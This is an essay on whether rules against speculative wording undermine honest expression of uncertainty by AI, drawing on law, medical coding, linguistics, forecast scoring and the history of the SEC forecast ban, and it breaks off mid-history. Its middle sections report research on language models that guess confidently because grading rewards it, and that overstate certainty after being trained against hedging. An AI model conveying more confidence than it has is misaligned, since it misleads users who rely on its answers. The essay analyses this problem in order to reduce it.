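# Whether Suppressing Speculative Language Undermines Honest Expression of Uncertainty in AI

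## What rules against speculation forbid and how they reach AI systems

Speculation is a claim made without adequate evidence, however confidently or cautiously it is worded. Many institutions forbid it. Courts exclude it from testimony, hospitals tell staff to leave it out of incident reports, and US rules bar brokers from making most projections of investment performance. AI language models now draft documents and answer questions in the same settings, so such rules have started to apply to them.

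Few people object to requiring evidence for claims, but compliance is hard to check. An editor or a piece of software can spot "may" and "could" immediately, while checking whether a claim has evidence takes work, so a rule about evidence can easily become a rule about vocabulary. An AI system that has to avoid those words might sound surer than it is or give an answer nobody can use. It might also write better, since many cautious phrases carry no information.

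### Terms

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "we estimate". Hedging and speculation are different, and either often occurs without the other. Someone who never saw the building is speculating if they say "The fire started in the kitchen", even though the sentence contains no hedge. A forecaster with a good model who says "It will probably rain tomorrow" is hedging, but the claim is not speculation because the model supports it. A no-speculation rule is any instruction, regulation or house style that forbids speculative claims or the words people associate with them.

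Research on AI often uses two standards of honesty about doubt. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims a calibrated speaker makes with 70% confidence are right. Faithful uncertainty is agreement between the confidence a system's words convey and its internal confidence, whether or not it is right. A model that is internally 60% sure and writes "probably" is faithful, even if such answers are right only a third of the time. Testing for faithfulness requires a way to measure wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) has a language model rate each statement's assertiveness from 0.0 to 1.0, with "almost certain" rated above "very good chance", for example. On this view, hedges express different degrees of confidence, and a ban on hedge words removes those distinctions.

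False confidence is wording that conveys more certainty than the speaker has. Evasiveness is withholding a useful answer, or obscuring it with generalities, when the speaker has relevant information. Abstention is openly declining to answer for lack of knowledge. If a system responds "I don't know the dose" when it has that information, it is being evasive rather than abstaining.

### What the rules forbid

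Under Rule 602 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness can testify only to matters of which they have "personal knowledge", meaning things they perceived for themselves. According to the drafters' note, this knowledge "is not an absolute" and may consist of "what the witness thinks he knows from personal perception". A witness who saw a car can therefore say "I think it was blue", but one who only read about the car in a newspaper can't testify that it was blue. Rule 701 also admits a lay witness's opinion if it rests rationally on what the witness perceived, helps the court and needs no specialist knowledge.

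The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs expert testimony. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The committee's note from 2000 adds that a judge must find testimony "properly grounded, well-reasoned, and not speculative", which is a test of its basis. The notes' guidance on wording is aimed at overconfidence. The 2023 note says forensic experts should avoid claims of "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" when their method is subjective, and that judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an inside account of the drafting, reports that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project for the President's science advisers, had asked the committee for standards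 to prevent overstatement in forensic testimony. An article in the Akron Law Review, *A Sensible Approach to Rule 702 Relevance* (2008), argues that experts in civil cases should have to state their opinions as probabilities, partly because this reduces speculation by jurors, who otherwise have to guess the likelihood themselves.

Hospital rules are blunter. The Victorian Department of Health's *Writing incident reports* (2018), a two-page guide for health staff in the Australian state of Victoria, includes the line "Opinions and inferences should be avoided". Its example of what to avoid is a statement that a man was under the influence of alcohol because staff smelt alcohol on his breath and heard him slur his speech. The approved version reports a blood test at twice the legal limit. The blood test is better evidence, but the rejected statement includes its grounds, and it is hard to call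 it speculation. Under the heading "Possible contributing factors", staff are also asked to record why the incident occurred, which requires inference.

There are still decent reasons for the strictness. *Risk Management*, an article from AAPC, an American association of medical coders, repeats a lawyer's story about a nursing home where a staff member wrote that a resident had choked to death on a hard-boiled egg. The autopsy found a stroke, which had confused the resident, who then somehow swallowed the egg whole. The staff member had stated speculation as fact, so a search for hedge words would have missed it. Another lawyer in the same article advises putting only the facts in the incident report and leaving the cause to a separate committee, which can infer it later with more evidence. Institutions also need to protect themselves. NSO, which sells liability insurance to nurses, describes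 a Michigan case in which a hospital argued that it didn't know what had caused an injury, although one of its own reports contained an opinion on the cause.

Rules on speculation about transport accidents have the same mixture of motives. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates these accidents with help from the airlines, manufacturers and unions concerned. Under the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), these parties "cannot speculate as to the cause of the accident". They can give the date of an aircraft's last major inspection, but they can't say that the aircraft had no relevant maintenance issues or that their equipment played no harmful part. Those statements are also judgments, so a flat denial breaks the rule just as a cautious guess would. The ban covers any analysis of the facts, well founded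 or not, because the board wants to coordinate what is said about the investigation and stop the parties from blaming one another. The board has itself been accused of speculation. According to General Aviation News' *AOPA calls for review of speculation in NTSB reports* (2017), a pilots' association complained that several official findings of "probable cause" blamed medical incapacitation despite other compelling evidence. The dispute was about the evidence, so the word "probable" did not settle it.

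Some hedges deserve suspicion. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, requires scientific support for health claims, and its *Health Products Compliance Guidance* warns advertisers that "Vague qualifying terms are inadequate". Writing that a supplement "may" have a benefit does not fix an unsupported claim. The agency thinks consumers are likely to read even "promising" and "preliminary" as praise for the product. It wants advertisers to convey how much scientific support a claim has and whether significant evidence contradicts it. If no disclosure can do that, they should change or drop the claim. A law-firm blog post, Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues New Guidance Regarding Health Products*, says in its summary that qualifying information "should not include" vague terms such as "may". This turns the FTC's warning that such terms aren't enough into an instruction to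 leave them out. The slip is small, and one example can't show how common such slips are, but a busy office could easily make the same one when turning forty pages of guidance into a checklist.

American medical billing has rules that apply directly to hedge words. In outpatient care, AAPC's *ICD-10* reports, coders must not record a diagnosis that the doctor has marked "probable", "suspected", "questionable" or the like. They code the symptoms or test results instead, as AAFP's *Three things to remember when choosing a code without a diagnosis* (2019) explains. The rule for hospital inpatients is the reverse. If the diagnosis at discharge is still "probable" or "possible", the hospital's coder is to "code the condition as if it existed", according to the instruction quoted in RACmonitor's *Don’t be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*. "Probable pneumonia" could therefore be coded as a cough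 for an outpatient but as pneumonia for an inpatient. The current edition of the rules, the CDC's *ICD-10-CM FY27 Guidelines* (2026), still has separate entries headed "Uncertain Diagnosis". Neither rule stops the doctor from writing "probable", but the outpatient rule gives a doctor who wants the diagnosis on the bill a reason to leave the word out. Whether doctors act on that reason is a separate question.

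### How the rules reach AI systems

The most direct route is an instruction from the operator, the business that deploys an AI model. Operators write standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message, and a hospital or a bank can put "do not speculate" there, or paste in a house style guide that tells writers to avoid "may" and "could". The model then has to work out what the phrase covers, usually without the pages of explanation that a court or an advertiser would have. Most operators keep these instructions private, so it is hard to know how often they ban claims and how often words. (AI developers' own specifications, their written statements of how their models should behave, are easier to inspect.)

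A compliance filter checks the model's finished draft for forbidden wording and blocks the text or sends it back for another try. The simplest version is a word list, which is crude. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025), a study of peer review at AI conferences, includes "if", "can", "clearly" and "weird" in its list of hedges, along with "perhaps" and "unsure". That may be adequate for research on thousands of reviews, where errors can average out, but a filter built on the same list would stop "Call a doctor if the rash spreads". It would also stop the first sentence of *Rule 602*, where "may" gives permission and doesn't express doubt.

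*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) illustrates a deeper problem with counting hedges. The study examines online tools that report on a company's duties under the European Union's AI law, and it scores their reports as less "determinate" the more they rely on softened or conditional language. It reasonably criticizes one report for warning that certain obligations "may apply" without explaining how the user could find out. But it also observes that the reports often fail to separate uncertainty due to missing facts from qualifications that the law itself requires. A count of softened phrases treats the two alike, even though the user can resolve the uncertainty by supplying the facts, while deleting the qualifications would misstate the law.

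Training is the best-documented route. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published some of its grading criteria in *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name. The criteria favour a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. They also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", which Moonshot's researchers say often lose marks as uninformative or performative. The researchers list this as a limitation and concede that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty" as a result. They don't report how often it does, so the report is good evidence that a developer has trained a model against hedging but weaker evidence of the effect. A habit from training reaches every business that uses the model, and an operator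 can't remove it by deleting an instruction.

AI graders differ in how they define and score hedging. *Jagged Judges* (2026) asks an AI grader to rate hedging from 1 to 5 and defines it as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. This is harmless enough as a measurement, but a developer who used the score as a penalty would train the model to drop counterarguments along with its doubts. *ReportLogic* (2026) instead credits a report for "appropriate qualifiers" and for avoiding absolute claims. Graders can also score hedges too generously. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, an audit of 1,599 responses found that AI judges gave wordy answers higher scores than short refusals. The correlation between length and score was 0.60 (1 would be a perfect match) when the model had no information about the person, and near zero when it had facts. The padding included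 phrases like "I'm not sure but...". A model trained on those scores would learn to give wordy, hedged answers when it should abstain, which is roughly the habit that Moonshot's criteria would penalise.

### One finding in four versions

Suppose that in a trial, 14 of 200 patients on a drug had raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage, against 7 of 200 on placebo. The rates are 7.0% and 3.5%, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.07 × 0.93/200 + 0.035 × 0.965/200), or about 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 7.9 points. An author could report this result in any of the following ways.

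| Version | Sentence | Contains "may", "might" or "could"? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely confident | The drug doubles the risk of raised liver enzymes. | No |
| Evasive | Investigators monitored liver enzymes throughout the trial and continue to review the data. | No |
| Vaguely hedged | The drug may affect liver enzymes in some patients. | Yes |
| Calibrated | Liver enzymes rose in 14 of 200 patients on the drug (7.0%) and 7 of 200 on placebo (3.5%), a difference of 3.5 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to 7.9). | No |

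The rate in the trial doubled, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect as well as with nearly eight extra cases per hundred patients. "The drug has no effect on liver enzymes" would also be falsely confident, in the other direction. The evasive sentence could be entirely true, and the vague one is true of many drugs but gives the reader neither a direction nor a size. The interval in the calibrated version expresses uncertainty better than a hedge would, because over many trials, intervals calculated this way contain the true difference about 95% of the time, which is calibration in the strict sense.

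So a writer who has the trial data can report this finding honestly without a hedge word, and loses nothing essential under a word ban. But a model answering from memory has no interval to give in place of "may" when it makes a guess like one of the sample statements in *MetaFaith*, that a film's screenwriter "may have been Rob Reiner". It could give a percentage, if it can report its own confidence accurately, or it could abstain.

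Of the sentences in the table, a filter for "may", "might" and "could" would block only the vague one. The quickest fix is to delete the flagged word, but the result, "The drug affects liver enzymes in some patients", passes the filter and claims more than the trial found. A rule against claims the evidence doesn't support would block that sentence and allow the calibrated one. It would also allow the evasive sentence, which makes no claim about the drug. A better writer or model might respond to the filter by going back to the trial's numbers rather than just deleting the word.

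## Theory: what an honest speaker loses when hedging is forbidden

Whether deleting a hedge does harm depends on its function in the sentence. Linguists have classified hedges by function since the early 1970s. Their categories are a useful starting point because a ban on hedge words removes several kinds of hedge, only some of which should go.

### What hedges do

The linguistic use of the term "hedge" goes back at least to Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973, first published in 1972), which applied it to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with blurred edges. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had people rank animals by how well they matched the idea of a bird. Robins came first, followed by eagles, chickens, penguins and finally bats. Hedges pick out positions on such a scale. "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while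 "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin simply is one. Lakoff's list of several dozen hedges includes "roughly", "technically" and "very", but not "may", "probably" or "perhaps".

Words like "sort of" have little to do with doubt. On Lakoff's rough curve of tallness for American men, a man of 5'9" is tall to degree 0.55, and measuring him again won't change that. If an editor cuts "sort of" from "He is sort of tall", the claim changes, but the speaker sounds no surer.

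Research on hedging only later took up the hedges that no-speculation rules mostly target. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied how doctors talked to one another in a large paediatric intensive-care unit, and found a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine as well as about the emotional and ethical questions. They split hedges into two types, which Viadrina's *Hedging*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, illustrates with two examples. "His feet were sort of blue" contains an approximator, which makes the content of the claim less precise. "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without changing its content. Deleting either hedge leaves "His feet were blue", which gets the colour wrong in the first case and overstates how sure the doctor was in the second.

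The distinction is less clear in practice than in theory, since "He was about forty" and "I think he was forty" both warn the listener not to rely on the number. Viadrina agrees with Skelton, a critic who thought the distinction held up only in the abstract. But it does expose a fault in word lists, because a filter that blocks "about" and "roughly" along with "perhaps" will make even a fully confident writer inaccurate.

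In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Hyland (2005) uses interviews with academics and counts from research articles to sort hedges by the reason for using them. Some hedges make a claim accurate. A biologist writes "X may cause Y" because the evidence supports only a possibility. Other hedges, such as "it seems that" and "the model implies", distance writers from a judgment because they could lose face if it proves wrong. A third group, including "we suggest" and "I believe", shows respect for readers by presenting a claim as one position that colleagues are free to reject.

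A rule against speculation should remove protective hedges, at least where they let a writer make a claim without evidence and disown it later. It can usually remove respectful hedges too, since a nurse filling in an incident report has no need to defer to rival scholars. However, "I believe" also marks a statement as opinion, which a reader may want to know. The rule should keep the hedges that make claims accurate, because without them the writer would claim more than the evidence supports.

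The same words serve all three purposes. "This drug may damage the liver" could be a careful summary of weak evidence or a way to avoid blame, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to find a single motive for a given hedge. Viadrina holds that no expression is a hedge in itself, so nobody can draw up a definitive list. Some scholars count impersonal and agentless constructions as hedges because they hide who vouches for a claim. If a filter blocks "may", "might" and "could", a writer can therefore switch to "the data suggest", which if anything protects the writer better. A word ban is likely to restrict people who hedge openly the most.

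### The cost in numbers

The Brier score, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) to grade weather forecasts, makes it easier to see how much an honest speaker loses. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

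The score rewards honesty. Suppose a claim has a true probability p and the speaker states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty in the matter itself, which no wording can remove. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose a calibrated speaker makes equal numbers of claims at 95%, 70% and 50% confidence. If she states the percentages, her expected scores are 0.0475, 0.21 and 0.25, an average of 0.169. If a rule forbids her to express any doubt, she can either make all the claims flatly or state only those above 90% and leave two thirds unsaid. If she makes them all, a reader who has learned that she is right 72% of the time overall can assign 72% to every claim, while a reader who takes her at her word assigns 100%.

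| What the reader gets | Probability the reader gives each claim | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest percentages | 95%, 70% or 50% | 0.169 |
| Only the claims above 90% | 95% if stated, 50% if unsaid | 0.183 |
| Flat claims from a speaker with a known record | 72% | 0.203 |
| Nothing at all | 50% | 0.250 |
| Flat claims, taken as certain | 100% | 0.283 |

The increase from 0.169 to 0.203 comes from losing the distinctions between claims. It equals the variance of the three confidence levels, so it would be zero for a speaker whose claims were all at 72%. The increase from 0.203 to 0.283 comes from false confidence. It equals (1 − 0.717)², or about 0.080, which is more than twice the first increase. The trusting reader would do better to ignore the speaker and treat each claim as a coin toss.

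Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Murphy's 1993 remark that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts generally brings the "largest possible reduction in quality and value". That seems too strong as a general rule, because readers who know a forecaster's track record do much better than those who take forecasts at face value. But it describes the more trusting readers fairly well, and someone who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar subject may have no track record to go by.

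Silence appears to do little harm in the table, with an expected score of 0.183, because the table assumes a reader who would otherwise put even odds on the unsaid claims. Such a reader learns nothing from a 50% claim. But if a doctor is 50% sure that a patient has a rare infection, and her colleagues would have put the chance at 10%, they learn something from her estimate. If the reader starts from 10% on every unsaid claim, the expected score for silence rises to 0.343, worse than anything in the table. Silence does more harm than false confidence once the reader's starting point falls below about 20%. Neither failure is always worse, but withholding a claim does the most harm when it would have surprised the reader.

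The score also doesn't measure how people act on the claims. Suppose a reader should act only on claims that are at least 75% likely. If the speaker gives honest percentages, the reader acts on the 95% claims and not on the others. A ban on hedging could make her too timid or too bold, depending on how much she knows about the speaker. If she knows that 72% of the speaker's flat claims turn out to be true, she acts on none of them, even those that are nearly certain. If she takes the claims as certain, she acts on all of them.

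A speaker who can't express doubt must either assert each doubtful claim or leave it out. (If the rule bans hedge words but allows percentages, she can avoid this loss by giving a percentage.) A rule that restricts her wording but still requires an answer pushes her towards false confidence. For example, an operator might tell a model to answer every customer and never write "may". A rule that penalizes every statement she can't prove pushes her towards silence instead. That silence is evasive unless she says that she has a view but is less than 90% sure of it, which at least tells the reader there is something to follow up.

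### What grading does to guessing

The choice between asserting and withholding depends on the penalty for being wrong, and for AI systems, test designers often set that penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test designers have set it at zero. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible falsehood that a model produces with confidence. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked an open-source model to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

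Pretraining explains part of this. A model learns patterns from a huge body of text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, so pretraining alone doesn't explain why the guesses survive.

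Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' guessing to right-or-wrong grading. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They prove that this holds whatever the test-taker believes. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, admitting ignorance could still score below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

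OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, but it shows how an accuracy table can hide that effect.

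The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still worth 0. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point and at t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75 it is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which doesn't fit its own formula and would put the break-even point at 67%.)

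Suppose the speaker with three levels of confidence takes a test. Under right-or-wrong grading, she expects 0.72 points per question if she answers everything and 0.32 if she answers only when she is 95% sure, so she should guess. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, her expected score is 0.80 for an answer she is 95% sure of, −0.20 for one she is 70% sure of and −1.00 for one she is 50% sure of. She then expects −0.13 points per question if she answers everything and 0.27 if she answers only when she is 95% sure.

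Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream tests to penalize wrong answers, because a few extra tests for hallucination would make little difference while all the well-known rankings still rewarded guessing. They also want the test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies too much from one use to another. With a stated threshold, one model can do well at every threshold, whereas a hidden penalty forces developers to guess which trade-off between errors and missing answers will score best.

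The argument about incentives is convincing, but a proof about the best strategy doesn't measure how much of any real model's guessing comes from its grades. The argument also assumes that a model adjusts to the rules it is given, which may not happen. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for errors and found that the models' stated confidence barely changed. Their confidence still ranked their answers usefully, but they failed to abstain when they should have. Stating a threshold may therefore do little unless training also teaches a model to act on it.

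A bigger gap for hedging is that the proof concerns people or models that decline to answer, while a hedge is usually attached to an answer. If the grader marks "It was probably 1879" as correct, right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor punishes "probably". The hedge is punished only if the grader takes marks off for it, as Moonshot's criteria for Kimi K2 often did. The penalty for wrong answers also has the same drawback as the rule that allowed only claims above 90%. At t = 0.75, the best strategy leaves two thirds of the questions unanswered, and a reader can't tell a 70% answer from a 50% one because both are withheld. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" make a "false trichotomy" and that hedging is another way to signal doubt.

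Graders can restore credit for degrees of confidence between answering and abstaining by using many thresholds at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) observes that training methods built on a fixed penalty give only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a probability p and averages the reward over every threshold t from 0 to 1. Multiplying the points at each threshold by 1 − t keeps the penalties from growing without limit, and makes a right answer worth 1 − t and a wrong one −t. The model counts as answering whenever p is at least t, so adding up over all the thresholds gives p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubled, those are 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which is one point for being right minus the Brier score. A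 grader who gave every threshold equal weight on this scale would therefore reward honest percentages.

### The case that a ban loses nothing

All of these calculations assume that the speaker hedges honestly. The best argument for banning hedges is that people often don't, and that their hedges no longer give readers any information.

The case for a ban starts from the fact that hedging can carry no penalty. A writer who makes a flat claim and turns out to be wrong looks foolish, while one who wrote "may" can say the claim was tentative, a motive that Viadrina also describes. If hedging protects writers without any penalty, it makes sense for them to hedge everything, including claims they are 95% sure of. Every claim then comes with the same "may", so the reader can't use the word to tell strong claims from weak ones. The best she can do is give each claim the writer's overall rate of 72%,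 as she would without hedges. Her expected score is therefore 0.203 with or without the ban, though the ban gives her slightly less to read.

There is evidence that writers often hedge for reasons other than doubt. On a teaching page, City University of Hong Kong tells students that a certain amount of hedging has become a convention of English academic style. Viadrina cites findings that Finnish students hedged more than American students in argumentative essays and, from another researcher, that women frequently used hedges to show solidarity with the listener rather than to express uncertainty. In Hyland's sample of 56 research articles, marketing papers had 20.0 hedges per thousand words and electrical engineering papers had 8.2. Some of that gap may reflect real uncertainty, since marketing researchers have less control over their variables, but Hyland also attributes it to what each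 field's readers expect. A reader who doesn't know a writer's conventions can't tell how much doubt a given "may" expresses.

A ban might also improve the claims themselves, because a writer who can't write "may" has a reason to check. Suppose the ban led the speaker to look up every claim she had been 70% sure of, and she came away 95% sure one way or the other. Her flat claims would now be right 80% of the time, and a reader who knew this would expect a score of 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.160. That is better than the 0.169 from honest percentages without the checking. She would do better still, at 0.115, if she both checked and gave percentages, but an institution that finds it hard to order checking directly might reasonably try to encourage it with a ban.

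However, the speaker loses nothing only if her hedging is indiscriminate, and moderately careful hedging is quite valuable. In the table below, the speaker has only one hedge, "may", and the reader has learned how she uses it.

| How the speaker uses "may" | Share of hedged claims that are right | Share of flat claims that are right | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every claim | 72% | – | 0.203 |
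| On all the 70% and 50% claims and half of the 95% claims | 67% | 95% | 0.192 |
| On the 70% and 50% claims only | 60% | 95% | 0.176 |

A speaker who uses one vague word consistently provides about four fifths of the benefit that honest percentages would add. If she also hedges half of her strongest claims, that falls to about a third. So the dispute is about how often writers attach "may" to claims they are sure of, rather than whether the word is vague.

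A researcher who hedges a solid result also gives up some of the credit, because academic reputations, as Hyland describes them, depend on making the strongest claims the evidence supports. If this pressure affects how researchers write, hedges should become less common as a claim becomes established. Hyland found them almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same three disciplines. This is only partial support, because textbook authors have another reason to hedge less: they write for students, who are less likely than rival experts to attack them.

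An AI model in training has no reputation to protect, so the grader determines how a hedge affects its score. Penalising hedges across the board, as Moonshot's criteria tended to do, weakens the connection between hedging and doubt. So does rewarding hedged padding, as the AI judges in *Beyond Recall* did. A grader that uses the Brier score penalises doubt when the claim is true and confidence when it is false, which gives a model a reason to hedge only where it is unsure.

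Hedging every claim may still help a reader who would have taken flat statements as certain and expected a score of 0.283. Seeing "may" throughout the text might make that reader more cautious. But a single notice at the top giving the speaker's accuracy would do this better, so this is a weak reason to keep the individual hedges.

### What would decide between the two arguments

Whether hedges carry information about accuracy can be tested by sorting several hundred claims from one speaker into hedged and unhedged, then checking which are true. If both groups are right equally often, the hedges carry no such information, and on that count a ban does no harm. If the hedged claims are right 60% of the time and the unhedged ones 95%, a ban would destroy information. The comparison has to stay within one kind of question, because a model that hedged every medical answer and no geographical one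 could produce a gap that readers might have inferred from the topic alone. Researchers have made this comparison on AI models, and have also tested whether the models' hedges match their internal confidence.

A gap in accuracy matters only if readers respond to it. If people act the same way on "may cause" as on "causes", nobody is using the information in the hedge, and clearer wording or a number might be a better remedy.

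Finally, someone has to test a ban by asking the same speaker the same questions with and without it, and recording how many get an answer, how many of the flat claims are right, and whether percentages or sources replace the missing hedges. If the claims that used to carry a "may" reappear as flat statements and are right no more often than before, the ban has produced false confidence. If the speaker drops them without saying so, it has produced evasiveness. Those who favour a ban should expect the same claims to reappear with better support. The count has to include dropped claims, since a speaker who skips every hard question will look more accurate without having checked anything.

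## Legal history: the American ban on financial forecasts and how it was relaxed

For nearly forty years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, barred companies from including financial forecasts in the documents they filed with it. The SEC dropped this policy during the 1970s, so company reporting can be compared with and without a ban. The comparison is only a rough guide to the effects of a rule against speculation. The ban was much broader than such a rule because it covered every forecast, including those backed by good evidence. Companies also had another reason to avoid forecasts, since shareholders could sue over one that turned out wrong.

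### Why the SEC kept forecasts out

The ban was unwritten. In *Forecasts*, a speech he gave as the SEC's chief accountant, Burton (1973) said the staff enforced it by objecting to anything in a filing that looked like a projection. In *Forecasting*, Sommer (1974), an SEC commissioner who had earlier practised law, recalled the staff's "almost paranoid hostility" to estimates.

The SEC's *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994), a later review of the policy, gives two main reasons for it. The agency considered forecasts inherently unreliable, and it expected unsophisticated investors to put too much weight on them.

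Harry Heller, a former SEC official, wrote the best-known defence of the ban in 1961, and Burton quoted it in his speech. Heller argued that the Securities Act of 1933 dealt only with facts. Companies should supply them, and investors could then predict the future as well as anyone. Experts could speak with authority only where they had professional knowledge, and no known training would "qualify anyone as a clairvoyant". A company that published a forecast would therefore be claiming a competence it didn't have.

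This treats every forecast as speculation by definition. It also assumes that an outsider with last year's accounts can predict earnings as well as managers with this year's budget, which is hard to believe. Burton gave a more practical reason. Accountants had standards for reporting past results but none for preparing forecasts, so a reader couldn't tell a careful forecast from a careless one. A prospectus, the document a company gives potential buyers of its securities, could also stay in use long after the assumptions behind a forecast had changed.

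In 1969 an SEC study group led by Commissioner Francis Wheat reexamined the policy. Its report accepted that most investment decisions depend on estimates of future earnings but still recommended keeping the ban. Readers knew that filings were factual and that the SEC reviewed them, so the group feared that inexperienced investors would trust a projection in a filing more than it deserved.

In the 1972 law review article *Nits, Grits, and Soft Information in SEC Filings*, Schneider called this argument circular. Investors trusted everything in a filing because the SEC had kept out whatever companies couldn't verify. If filings began to include forecasts, investors would stop assuming that every statement was certain. That seems plausible, but Schneider had no evidence of how quickly they would learn, and some might have lost money in the meantime.

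### What the filings lost

Schneider, a securities lawyer, used the term "soft information" for what the SEC kept out. It included forecasts, plans, opinions of management's ability, explanations of motive, and claims about the present that a company couldn't prove, such as its market share. A company could mention a property purchase if it had a firm agreement to buy in ten days, but it couldn't say that it expected to open a hundred branches over five years if it hadn't chosen the sites.

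Even the "hard" figures contained forecasts. A company's reported profit depends partly on how many customers it expects to default and how long it expects its machines to last. William Casey, the SEC's chairman, complained in 1972 that accountants, by reporting a single number, had encouraged the public to see accounting as an exact science. So the policy excluded predictions that companies labelled as such but allowed predictions inside a precise-looking profit figure, where readers could easily miss them. This is the clearest case of false confidence in this history, although accounting conventions were at least as much to blame as the SEC.

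The more common failure was silence, and it affected good news more than bad. The SEC generally barred favourable soft information but could require a company to disclose soft information that was specific and very negative. A company might have to report an inefficient plant or trouble with a union, but couldn't praise its plant or its labour relations. Schneider saw some sense in this, since buying a bad security is worse than missing a good one. However, existing shareholders deciding whether to sell also need the good news, and they can lose money when it is understated. In the Texas Gulf Sulphur case, shareholders lost millions of dollars by selling after a press release played down a mineral discovery. The SEC's ban didn't cause those losses, because the release wasn't an SEC filing and the court found bad faith.

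Filings also contained plenty of boilerplate, standard warnings that companies attach regardless of content. Schneider complained that the same disclaimer followed every plan, without any estimate of the odds. He recalled one company whose position got worse between its first filing and its final prospectus. The first version was already so gloomy that the lawyers couldn't make the warning any stronger.

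Readers couldn't tell which warnings mattered, just as they can't when every claim carries a "may". The ban on forecasts made this worse, because probabilities would have separated the serious risks from the remote ones. Casey blamed lawyers protecting their clients for documents "so carefully hedged that few investors can make use of them". The filings had too many hedges and too few forecasts, so a rule that only removed the hedges would not have helped.

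The demand for provable statements improved some wording. One company wanted to describe copies from its office machines as "permanent", at a time when many copies faded in sunlight. Its lawyers weren't sure what the word meant, and the prospectus instead compared the copies' resistance to fading with that of ordinary print. Schneider thought this was roundabout, but it gave readers a comparison that "permanent" did not.

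Meanwhile, executives kept publishing forecasts in shareholder letters and press releases, and some privately told favoured analysts that their estimates were "in the ball park". Sommer reported that many published forecasts were far off and that people suspected carelessness or manipulation in some of them. Because the SEC kept forecasts out of filings, its staff didn't review them. Large investors could often get forecasts that were unavailable to the small investors the policy was meant to protect.

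Most of this evidence comes from lawyers and officials who favoured a change, and they offered examples rather than counts. Burton saw little sign that published forecasts had misled investors, but he didn't cite any study. Schneider conceded that companies had accepted the ban because leaving forecasts out protected them from lawsuits. If so, lifting the ban wouldn't be enough to make them publish forecasts.

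### From a ban to a test of evidence

Casey suggested in 1971 that the SEC consider allowing forecasts. Academic critics agreed. Homer Kripke, a law professor, compared the SEC to an intelligence staff that refused to estimate the enemy's strength in case it was wrong. Instead, the staff sent its commanders reliable information about the Second World War. In late 1972 the SEC held hearings with 53 witnesses and received over 200 letters. Many companies wrote to oppose compulsory forecasts, but Burton found little support for leaving the policy as it was.

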